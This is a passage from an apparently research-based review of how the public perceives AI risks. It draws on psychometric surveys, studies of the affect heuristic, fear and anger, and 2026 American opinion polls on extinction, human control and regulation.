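This correlation is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the scenarios differ in how harmful they would be. Likely but fairly harmless developments, such as AI that learns faster than humans, pull it towards zero. A fairer test would compare scenarios of similar severity, which nobody measured, though the overall ratings are a rough substitute. Among the 16 scenarios that participants disliked most, with overall ratings below −40, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.35 between risk and expectation. The positive sign fits the explanation,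 but 16 scenarios are too few to rule out chance.

Statements that name a harm provide better evidence. "AI threatens my private future" describes a risk to the participant, yet participants gave it a risk rating of only 14, and they gave "AI threatens my professional future" a 15. They considered both unlikely. Nearly a quarter of them were retired and had no professional future to lose, but that does not explain the low rating for private life. People seem to have given lower risk ratings to harms they did not expect to experience.

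Even so, an ambiguous risk scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the other scales produced equally strange results. Participants rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less negative overall than surveillance, and as less useless than AI that creates valuable works of art. Hardly anyone who imagined extinction as a real event would give these answers. Some participants may have found the idea absurd and ticked something near the middle of every scale, while others chose the extremes. An average would hide such a split, as it did for accidents in the home in the Norfolk survey. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick, heuristic evaluations instead of thorough assessments, and participants rating 15 statements in a survey that typically takes ten minutes have little time to work out what each would involve.

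The rating of 42 is therefore poor evidence of how bad people think extinction would be, or of how much they would give up to prevent it. To find out, a survey would have to ask separately how likely extinction is and how bad it would be if it happened.

### AI that recommends and AI that decides

Another approach is to ask which functions of an AI system make people feel threatened. An earlier American scale, by Liang and Lee, combined fears of robots making their own decisions, robots replacing workers, AI in general, and people trusting AI to do work. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, objected that this mixture prevents researchers from assessing AI's functions separately. Their scale distinguishes four functions: recognising something (such as a disease), predicting how it will develop, recommending an action, and deciding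 on one.

In autumn 2019, Kieslich and colleagues randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to consider AI in bank loans, job recruitment or medical treatment. Participants rated how threatening each function is, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening), using three similarly worded statements per function. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

| Function of the AI | Loans | Recruitment | Medicine |
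|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.09 | 3.17 | 1.92 |
| Predicts | 2.77 | 3.69 | 2.27 |
| Recommends | 3.10 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| Decides | 4.03 | 4.34 | 3.83 |

People found AI that makes decisions the most threatening in every setting. They rated it as more threatening than AI that makes recommendations by about 0.9 points for loans, 1.1 for recruitment and 1.5 for medicine, where they otherwise felt little threat. The later German survey fits this pattern. Its participants gave AI that decides on medical treatments a risk rating of 46, but gave AI that carries out medical diagnoses only 21.

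Kieslich and colleagues suggest, but only as a hypothesis, that people may object to a loss of human autonomy. A loss of personal control cannot easily explain the result for loans, because an applicant does not decide on her own loan even when a bank clerk handles it. When software replaces the clerk, she does lose a person who could listen to her, overrule the software or answer for a mistake, which is closer to a loss of institutional control. A patient may lose both kinds of control, because she can normally refuse a treatment that her doctor suggests. That could explain why the difference was largest in medicine, but it could also be largest there because the ratings for recommending started lower and had more room to rise.

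The design may exaggerate the contrast, since each person rated all four functions together and could easily notice how they differed. The panel was also unusually well educated, with 82 percent holding the highest German school-leaving certificate. The survey dates from 2019, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

The scale measures threat, which Kieslich and colleagues distinguish from fear. They build on psychological theories in which people become afraid when they see a threat and doubt that they can cope with it. Perceived control is central to these theories, but the scale has no question about coping. Kieslich and colleagues also asked participants how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. Higher threat ratings went with slightly more fear, and this link was about equally strong for all four functions, even though AI that decides seemed more threatening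 than AI that recommends.

### Autonomous machines and powerless people

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied who believes conspiracy theories about AI. They measured how autonomous people think AI is separately from how much control people feel they have over their own lives. In their first study, 300 Americans rated AI's autonomy, for example whether it could operate without any human help. The participants also answered questions about whether AI makes important areas of their lives uncontrollable and whether it makes them feel powerless.

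On scales from 1 to 7, autonomy averaged 3.66, lack of control 1.99 and powerlessness 1.98. People considered AI moderately independent, but few felt that it had taken away their control over work, free time or family. They also saw more threat to society (2.82) than to themselves (1.89).

Perceived AI autonomy correlated only weakly with lack of control (0.16) and powerlessness (0.19), accounting for less than 4 percent of the variation in either feeling. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that beliefs about AI's independence differ from beliefs about one's own control. Asking people whether AI can act by itself is therefore a poor way to identify who feels powerless.

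An autonomous system can still be under an operator's control. A thermostat can run all winter without help, but anyone in the house can turn it off. Zhao and colleagues asked whether AI needs people, but a system that doesn't need them may still follow their instructions.

Five of the conspiracy questions were about powerful people using AI for their own ends, and the other five were about AI itself acting against people, for example by collecting information to control humanity. Agreement with the two sets correlated at 0.78, so Zhao and colleagues combined them into a single score. AI safety researchers separate misuse from misalignment, but people who suspected one usually suspected the other. They may still distinguish the two, since general distrust could produce both suspicions. The label "conspiracy belief" is also too broad for some of the questions. One asks whether governments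 and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, and a person could agree just because she has read about surveillance.

Three experiments then tested whether greater autonomy makes people more suspicious. In the first, 400 people read about ShopWise, an invented AI system that recommends products in a shopping app. Half were told that it needs instructions from users, and the rest that it does not. The text also varied whether ShopWise serves the interests of users or of the app's developers. Conspiracy beliefs averaged 2.83 for the less autonomous version and 3.74 for the more autonomous one. The difference was smaller for an invented banking chatbot (2.59 and 3.13) and fell in between when the shopping experiment was repeated in the United States and China (2.73 and 3.43).

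Unlike the surveys, these experiments varied how autonomous the AI was and measured the effect. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of autonomous AI also involved possible invasions of privacy, so autonomy was not the only thing that varied. A shopping assistant that needs no instructions presumably learns what people want by watching them, and participants may have objected to being watched. The experiments also left out the questions about lack of control and powerlessness, so they cannot show whether more autonomous AI makes people feel less in control.

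### Who people think can control AI

The German expectation ratings come closest to showing whether people think humans will keep control of AI. On average, participants rated the scenario in which humans lose control of AI within ten years at 18, slightly on the "will happen" side and close to the average of 13 for all 71 scenarios.

None of these studies asked people how well governments, regulators or companies can prevent harm from AI, or whether they themselves have a say in how others use it. The 45 percent who put human control first may have feared that people are losing it, or they may have thought that it works and wanted to keep it. None of the studies that collected ratings after the launch of ChatGPT had people rate AI alongside hazards such as nuclear power and handguns, so its current place on the classic map is unknown.

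A survey could fill most of these gaps by asking separately whether the respondent, a regulator or the system's operators could prevent harm, and whether the people affected have any say. An experiment of the kind Slovic and colleagues suggested could go further by comparing versions of the same AI system that differ only in who can stop it. If dread fell only when respondents could stop the system themselves, personal control would be the kind that matters. If dread fell as much when a regulator could stop it, people might accept a technology they cannot control as long as they believe someone else can.

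## How fear affects judgments of likelihood and benefit

Psychologists have studied how feelings such as dread influence judgments of risk, which ought to depend on facts. They use the word affect for a quick sense that something is good or bad. They have good evidence that people's judgments of risk and benefit influence each other, but weaker evidence that strong feelings make people ignore probability, or that low perceived control explains why frightened people expect more harm. Most of the experiments concern other hazards, such as nuclear power and terrorism, so applying the results to AI takes some care.

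### The affect heuristic

Among technologies in use, risk and benefit probably rise together if they are related at all, because people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. But the riskier people consider something, the less beneficial they usually think it is. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, credit Alhakami and Slovic with a breakthrough in explaining this inverse link. In 1994, the two psychologists found that the link depended on how a person felt about a hazard in general.

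The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who feels uneasy about nuclear power may rate it as both risky and not very useful, although her unease is no evidence of how much electricity it produces. Relying on a feeling is much quicker than listing and weighing the pros and cons.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested this idea in two experiments. In one, hurrying people strengthened the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people with less time to deliberate to rely more on their feelings. In the other, they told people about a technology's risk or its benefit and checked whether their judgment of the other changed as well.

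Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read texts that made either the risk or the benefit of all three seem high or low, and rated them again. In one low-benefit text, participants read that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. The table shows how ratings of risk changed after texts about benefit, and how ratings of benefit changed after texts about risk.

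| Text emphasises | Other judgment | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit texts, which convinced people that the technologies were less useful but did not make them seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very risky. If AI follows the same pattern, warnings about its dangers would also make it seem less useful, but complaints that chatbots are useless would not make people more afraid of them.

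Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings cause these changes. Some participants may have understood "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Others may have subtracted the harm when judging the benefit, much as respondents in Gregory and Mendelsohn's data apparently subtracted some of the pleasure when judging risk. The American participants also reported their mood, and the inverse link was somewhat stronger among those in a better mood. Very few were in a bad mood, so we can learn little about frightened people from this result.

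### Insensitivity to probability

A person who cared only about the average loss would pay up to 20 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and up to $19.80 to avoid a 99 percent chance. People depart from this pattern. According to prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choices, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the distortion is greater for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. The mere possibility of such an outcome causes alarm or excitement, and a higher probability adds comparatively little.

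In one of their experiments, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent. For a chance of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. A 99-fold increase in likelihood therefore raised the median payment by less than half for the shock, but eighteenfold for the loss.

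Another of their experiments failed to replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain to get their chosen prize, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when they had a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction: 51 percent chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when the chance was 1 percent. FORRT's online record of replications lists this as the only replication of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The failure therefore does not refute the shock result, but it does weaken the general theory behind both.

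The theory seems to apply to an AI catastrophe. If it does, people would be almost as alarmed by a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as by a 10 percent chance. The German survey is weak evidence against this, since participants apparently rated extinction as less risky partly because they did not expect it. But they judged its likelihood themselves. To test for insensitivity to probability, researchers would have to tell different groups different odds and compare their reactions.

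### Fear, anger and control

The affect heuristic distinguishes only between good and bad feelings. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) argued that this is too simple, because fear and anger are both unpleasant but involve opposite beliefs. Frightened people are unsure what will happen and feel that circumstances will decide it, while angry people are sure what happened and hold someone responsible. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these beliefs over to unrelated judgments, so that fear makes the world seem riskier and anger makes it seem safer. They connected the sense of control with dread risk and the sense of certainty with unknown risk.

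In this theory, control mainly means that people, rather than circumstances, cause events. This is different from personal control. A woman who is furious that her employer has replaced her with software is certain that somebody made the decision, even though she may have no power over it.

Lerner and Keltner first tested the theory on 97 students in California. The students filled in questionnaires about how fearful and how angry they usually are, then estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 12 causes, such as strokes and floods, knowing that car accidents kill 50,000. More fearful students gave higher estimates and angrier students gave lower ones. More fearful students also tended to be angrier (a correlation of 0.48), so the analysis estimated the effect of each emotion with the other held constant. The result for anger only just reached statistical significance.

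Their next article, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), reported the same opposition between fear and anger when researchers induced the emotions, and found that people's sense of control helped to explain it. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner and colleagues, 2003) reported an experiment conducted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear increased their estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger reduced both. One of the researchers says in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008) that pilot tests had identified news clips that triggered fear and others that triggered anger. Inducing emotions gives better evidence of cause than questionnaires do, but the clips also differed in the information they contained, which could have changed people's estimates by itself.

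A large replication supports the claim about fear more strongly than the claim about anger. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four studies in the 2001 article with 780 Americans. Participants judged their chances of experiencing 23 events, including a heart attack, a car theft and a good job offer. With the other emotions held constant, more fearful people were less optimistic overall and angrier people were more optimistic, as the theory predicts.

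The result for anger came entirely from judgments about good events. For bad events, Lu and colleagues found that angrier people were more pessimistic, and the association was about as strong as it was for fear (coefficients of −0.20 for anger and −0.22 for fear). This result is more relevant to AI risk, which concerns bad events. However, they did not repeat the study that induced emotions, so their findings don't show how a sudden burst of anger affects these judgments.

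They also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, comes with a low sense of certainty and control. Hopeful people were more optimistic about events whose controllability and certainty were ambiguous. If a low sense of certainty and control determined how risky the future seems, they should have been more pessimistic. Fear may therefore raise risk estimates mainly because it is unpleasant, and the low sense of control that accompanies it may matter less than Lerner and Keltner thought.

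Fear also does not reliably predict whether people will accept a risk. In the original study, more fearful people were less willing to gamble in a hypothetical choice between two public health programmes, but the replication did not find this. Alempaki and colleagues likewise found no systematic effect on risk-taking when they primed over 1,900 people with good or bad experiences, though people who felt better took more risks.

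### Risk and benefit in the German survey

Brauner and colleagues found that the usual inverse link between perceived risk and usefulness holds for AI. When they averaged each person's ratings across the scenarios that person saw, people who considered AI riskier also considered it less useful. The link was much stronger among the public than among the academic AI experts. Brauner and colleagues then used the two sets of ratings to predict how positive or negative each person considered the scenarios overall.

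| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk in the overall verdict | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in the overall verdict | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Variance in verdicts explained | 82% | 55% |

The weights mean that if two members of the public consider AI equally useful but one rates its risk 10 points higher, that person's verdict will tend to be 3.6 points more negative. Among experts, the difference would be about 2 points. Brauner and colleagues describe the weights as standardised (adjusted for how widely each set of ratings varies), but they do not match the published correlations, which imply standardised weights for risk of −0.33 for the public and −0.23 for experts. The public still gives risk more weight than experts do, but by a smaller margin. Both groups give more weight to benefit than to risk.

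This is roughly what the affect heuristic predicts. People who know little about AI can rely on a general feeling about it, while experts can draw on other knowledge and more easily judge the same system to be both useful and dangerous. For example, experts rated AI that "knows everything about me" as very risky (74) but slightly useful (9), while the public rated it as less risky (61) but fairly useless (−22). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages for single scenarios are imprecise.

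If one general attitude towards AI produces both ratings, risk and benefit should be unrelated among people who share the same overall verdict. Calculations from the published correlations show that holding the verdict constant changes the correlation between risk and benefit from −0.64 to 0.04 among the public, and from −0.30 to almost exactly zero among experts. This fits a common source but cannot confirm it, because holding the verdict constant would also raise the correlation if people reached their verdicts by weighing risks against benefits.

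Even if judgments of risk and benefit have a common source, that source could be a person's values rather than a feeling. Someone who thinks that only people should care for the elderly may consider a care robot harmful because it replaces human company, and useless because it cannot provide any. Both judgments follow from her principle, whatever her mood. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found some evidence that values matter. Among 400 Americans, more socially conservative people saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars, and felt less comfortable relying on it. But conservatism alone explained only 2 percent of the variance in perceived risk for diagnosis and 5 percent for cars. They also measured comfort instead of benefit, and conservative values could themselves affect these judgments through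 feelings.

Ordinary reasoning could produce the same pattern. A patient who believes that diagnostic software makes many mistakes should conclude that it is both dangerous and of little use, because both judgments depend on its accuracy. Experts may know of other dangers unrelated to accuracy, such as leaks of patient data, which would weaken the link between their ratings of risk and benefit. The link could also be weaker among experts because people who chose a career in AI differ less from one another in their general attitude towards it.

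Brauner and colleagues offer another explanation, that people adjust their ratings to avoid holding conflicting views. They did not measure feelings separately from the overall verdict, so they cannot tell whether a bad feeling about AI leads people to see more risk or seeing more risk leads to the bad feeling.

### How to separate feeling from reasoning

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing people's feelings without giving them a new reason to think AI is dangerous. A frightening article about an AI accident would not work, because it also contains evidence about AI.

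Researchers could instead show one randomly chosen group a frightening film scene unrelated to AI, such as a climber losing her grip, and show another group a dull one. Both groups would rate the risk and usefulness of the same AI systems. Random assignment would make the groups similar in values and knowledge, so if the frightened group rated the systems as both riskier and less useful, fear would almost certainly be the cause. Before the ratings, the researchers could remind half of each group that films affect people's moods. Lerner and Keltner describe evidence that people stop relying on a feeling once they attribute it to an irrelevant source, such as the weather. If the reminder removed the difference between the groups' ratings, that would suggest people had been treating their fear as information about AI.

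Even if the film had no effect, the affect heuristic could still be right, because fear of falling off a cliff may not influence judgments the way a long-standing dislike of AI does. Researchers could test this by giving everyone identical facts about an AI system but varying whether its voice is pleasant or unpleasant. They would need to check that participants did not take the unpleasant voice as a sign of poor engineering.

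A third film, chosen to make people angry, would test whether the kind of emotion matters. Participants could also say how likely a particular harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could prevent it. If fear and anger raised the risk ratings equally but only fear made the harm seem harder to prevent, the loss of perceived control would accompany fear but not explain why frightened people see more risk.

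## What opinion polls show about fear of AI

In 2026 polls, most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, think it is developing too fast, and want independent safety standards. But far fewer people call an AI catastrophe likely than say they are concerned about one, and very few put AI among the most important political issues. The poll questions measure different things, and almost none measure dread or beliefs about who can control AI.

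### Concern about human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

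This question is easy to say yes to, because it asks about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and a threat need not succeed. The answers don't measure how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned, as they might be about a 1 percent chance of their house burning down. Someone who thinks extinction is much more likely may be less concerned because they have grown used to the idea. Roser takes the result to mean that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if the risk can be of any size.

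The polling company YouGov asks whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of humanity, a more definite outcome. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives are concerned. Both figures are below Quinnipiac's 73 percent for the whole public. The wording may explain part of the gap, but the two pollsters also recruit people differently.

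A Politico poll, also from September, came closer to measuring likelihood. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of 2,064 adults called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. These words have no fixed numerical values, so one person may call a 1 percent risk moderate while another uses the same word for 30 percent. Because the statement contains "could", people who chose "almost certain" might have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it will almost certainly be powerful enough to.

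In late May and early June, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
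| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| The Argument | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |

Fewer people choose an answer when it commits them to more. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because The Argument ran its poll before September, when the heads of several AI companies publicly called for a slowdown. Even so, "73 percent are concerned" and "27 percent think it likely" are compatible, and quoting only one is misleading.

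### Fears that people don't raise themselves

The Argument's poll also shows how little the fear of extinction affects people's political priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, leaving only about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. That means roughly 7 percent of the people who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Given the rounding, this is not a clear difference.

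Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". AI competes with every other issue for two places on the list, and a voter may care about extinction but think it is distant or that no politician can prevent it. In that case, a low sense of control would keep her fear out of politics. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without much thought, since the pollster had raised the idea.

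The open-ended survey described by Slovic and colleagues showed that people can care about a danger without raising it themselves. A pollster who asks about extinction therefore learns how people respond to the idea, but not how often they think about it. Open questions can help pollsters find out. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and researchers transcribed and categorised them.

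People can also judge a risk to be large without feeling much fear. The question behind Landymore's headline, which calls the majority of Americans "terrified", was about the size of a risk. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) gives better evidence about emotion. In August 2026, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI and 30 percent as angry. Worry is milder than the dread measured in the psychometric studies, but few surveys ask about emotion at all. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 questions on attitudes to AI from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions from public opinion surveys cover what people know or believe about AI rather than how they feel or act.

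### Misuse, autonomous agents and jobs

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

These options correspond only roughly to misuse and loss of control. An autonomous agent can do a lot of harm while its operators can still stop it, which Bengio and colleagues would not count as loss of control. The option about people using AI could include fraudsters, armies and AI companies.

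A forced choice also shows which danger worries people more, but not how much either one worries them. Someone who is very worried about both dangers, but slightly more about misuse, gives the same answer as someone who thinks the idea of AI acting on its own is silly. The 33 percent are therefore not the only people who fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

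In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, without making them choose between the goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

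Respondents rated the goals one at a time, so they could call all of them important. They did distinguish between goals, since only about half gave such high ratings to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China. But almost nobody would oppose "human control", and, as in the German survey, the term does not specify which humans.

Different kinds of control are easily confused. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota quoted in the Associated Press story, said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was talking about his own lack of power, but if he had rated human control "extremely important" in a survey, readers could easily have taken his answer as a demand for better ways to shut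 AI down.

Other polls cover jobs and privacy but leave out loss of control. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63 percent thought it hurts privacy and 13 percent thought it helps. For job creation, the figures were 56 and 21 percent, and for the national economy, 42 and 27 percent. For people's daily lives, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by only 5 percentage points.

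None of these pollsters made people choose between loss of control, job losses and invasions of privacy, so their polls can't be used to rank the three. The AP-NORC ratings suggest that Americans care about human control roughly as much as they care about workers. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people had to choose between aims for governing AI, such as human control and transparency, rather than between dangers.

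### How wording and sampling change the results

Roser chose five American surveys from 2026 and compared their most general questions about AI. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. The surveys came from Pew Research Center (3,488 adults), Gallup (3,270), Quinnipiac (1,397), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320) and Ipsos (2,545), and all used probability samples, which recruit people at random.

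The gap varied widely. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI and allowed a middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives and didn't offer a middle answer.

| Survey | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 37% chose the middle answer |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | 11% gave no opinion |

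Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when they can, which leaves fewer giving a positive one. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If it did, removing the middle answer from Pew's question would have to add about 25 percentage points to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side. The questions also differ in substance, since someone who uses AI to check her spelling may expect it to do her more good than harm without being excited about it.

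Both questions also force people to sum up mixed feelings in one answer. When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately in the same March survey, 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were at least somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). These figures add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent must have been both. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21 percent expected both.

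The Wisconsin survey also contradicts the title of Roser's article, which says that Americans are more negative than positive "no matter how you ask". In the survey, 45.4 percent expected scientific and technological uses of AI to improve the average person's life, while 34.9 percent expected them to make it worse. CBS News likewise found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. Roser's conclusion holds for general questions about AI, but people answer more positively when the question focuses on science.

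#### Who answers the polls

Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Careless answers are one likely cause of such errors, and they distort rare opinions most, proportionally. If a tenth of respondents tick one of five options at random, each option gets 2 percentage points from them. An opinion that 1 percent of the public holds will then appear to have 2.9 percent support, nearly three times the true figure, while one that 50 percent hold will appear to have 47 percent.

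Opt-in polls can be a reasonable guide to large majorities. In an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The randomly recruited AP-NORC panel gave a fairly similar result in September: 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. These polls differ in their dates, populations and wording, but all three found a clear majority.

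The polls agree much less about which groups are most worried. In the Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report greater concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In Pew's survey, Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI is developing too quickly. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control.

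Margins of error do not capture these problems. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin is at most about 98 divided by the square root of n, in percentage points. For the 2,064 people in the Politico poll, this gives 2.2 points, which matches the published margin. A May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov had the same number of respondents but a margin of 2.7 points. The larger figure probably allows for weighting, in which pollsters count some people's answers more than others' to make the sample resemble the population, so the Politico poll is not necessarily more precise. Neither margin includes the effect of wording, which can be far larger than 2 or 3 points.

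### Slowing, pausing and regulating AI

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but support for a complete halt depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said the companies should slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two statements or gave no opinion.

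In Politico's poll, 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the possible benefits. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Donald Trump's voters.

The different answer options can explain the gap between 30 and 48 percent without any change in public opinion over the two weeks. People who wanted slower development had their own option in Quinnipiac's question, but in Politico's they had to choose between a pause and full speed. CBS News, whose poll came out between the other two, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The pause option also combined a policy with a judgment about AI's usefulness, so someone who wants a pause but thinks today's AI is nowhere near good enough would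 have had trouble answering.

People may answer differently again when a poll asks about a particular technology. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities. A voter could hold this view and still be happy for companies to keep improving medical software.

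Support for regulation is even broader. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent considered it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", was supported by 86 percent and opposed by 9 percent. But 77 percent in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents presumably saw the delay as a benefit, and their answers may not show what they would sacrifice for safety.

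Rutgers asked people to weigh regulation against innovation, which they are more likely to value. Fifty-nine percent said the government should strictly regulate AI because of its potential risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. That is still a majority, but it is much smaller than the 86 percent who supported independent safety standards. The tradeoff may not explain the whole gap, because "strict regulation" could cover far more than independent safety standards. To learn how much people would give up for regulation, pollsters would have to name a serious drawback, such as higher prices or a longer wait for new medicines.

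These policy questions also don't distinguish between kinds of control. Independent standards would strengthen institutional control, and might improve operator control if companies had to prove that they can shut their systems down. They would give little personal control to someone whose employer uses AI to assess her. Rutgers found concern about this as well, with 76 percent saying employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. Respondents were somewhat comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, but not with AI making the final decision, much like the Germans in the study by Kieslich and colleagues.

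### Surveys outside the United States

These results can't be taken as world opinion. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. The United States accounted for 28.3 percent of them, followed by Germany with 9.6 percent, Britain with 9.2 percent and China with 8.4 percent. Most of the studies dealt with AI in general or with particular uses such as health care. The reviewers were surprised that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was almost absent. Researchers therefore have little basis for comparing how people in different countries see the more extreme risks.

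In a January 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Across North America and Europe, most people did not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, but they generally thought it more likely to increase unemployment than to reduce it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that American participants saw AI as a greater threat to society than to themselves. Dreksler and colleagues warn that findings in this field quickly become outdated.

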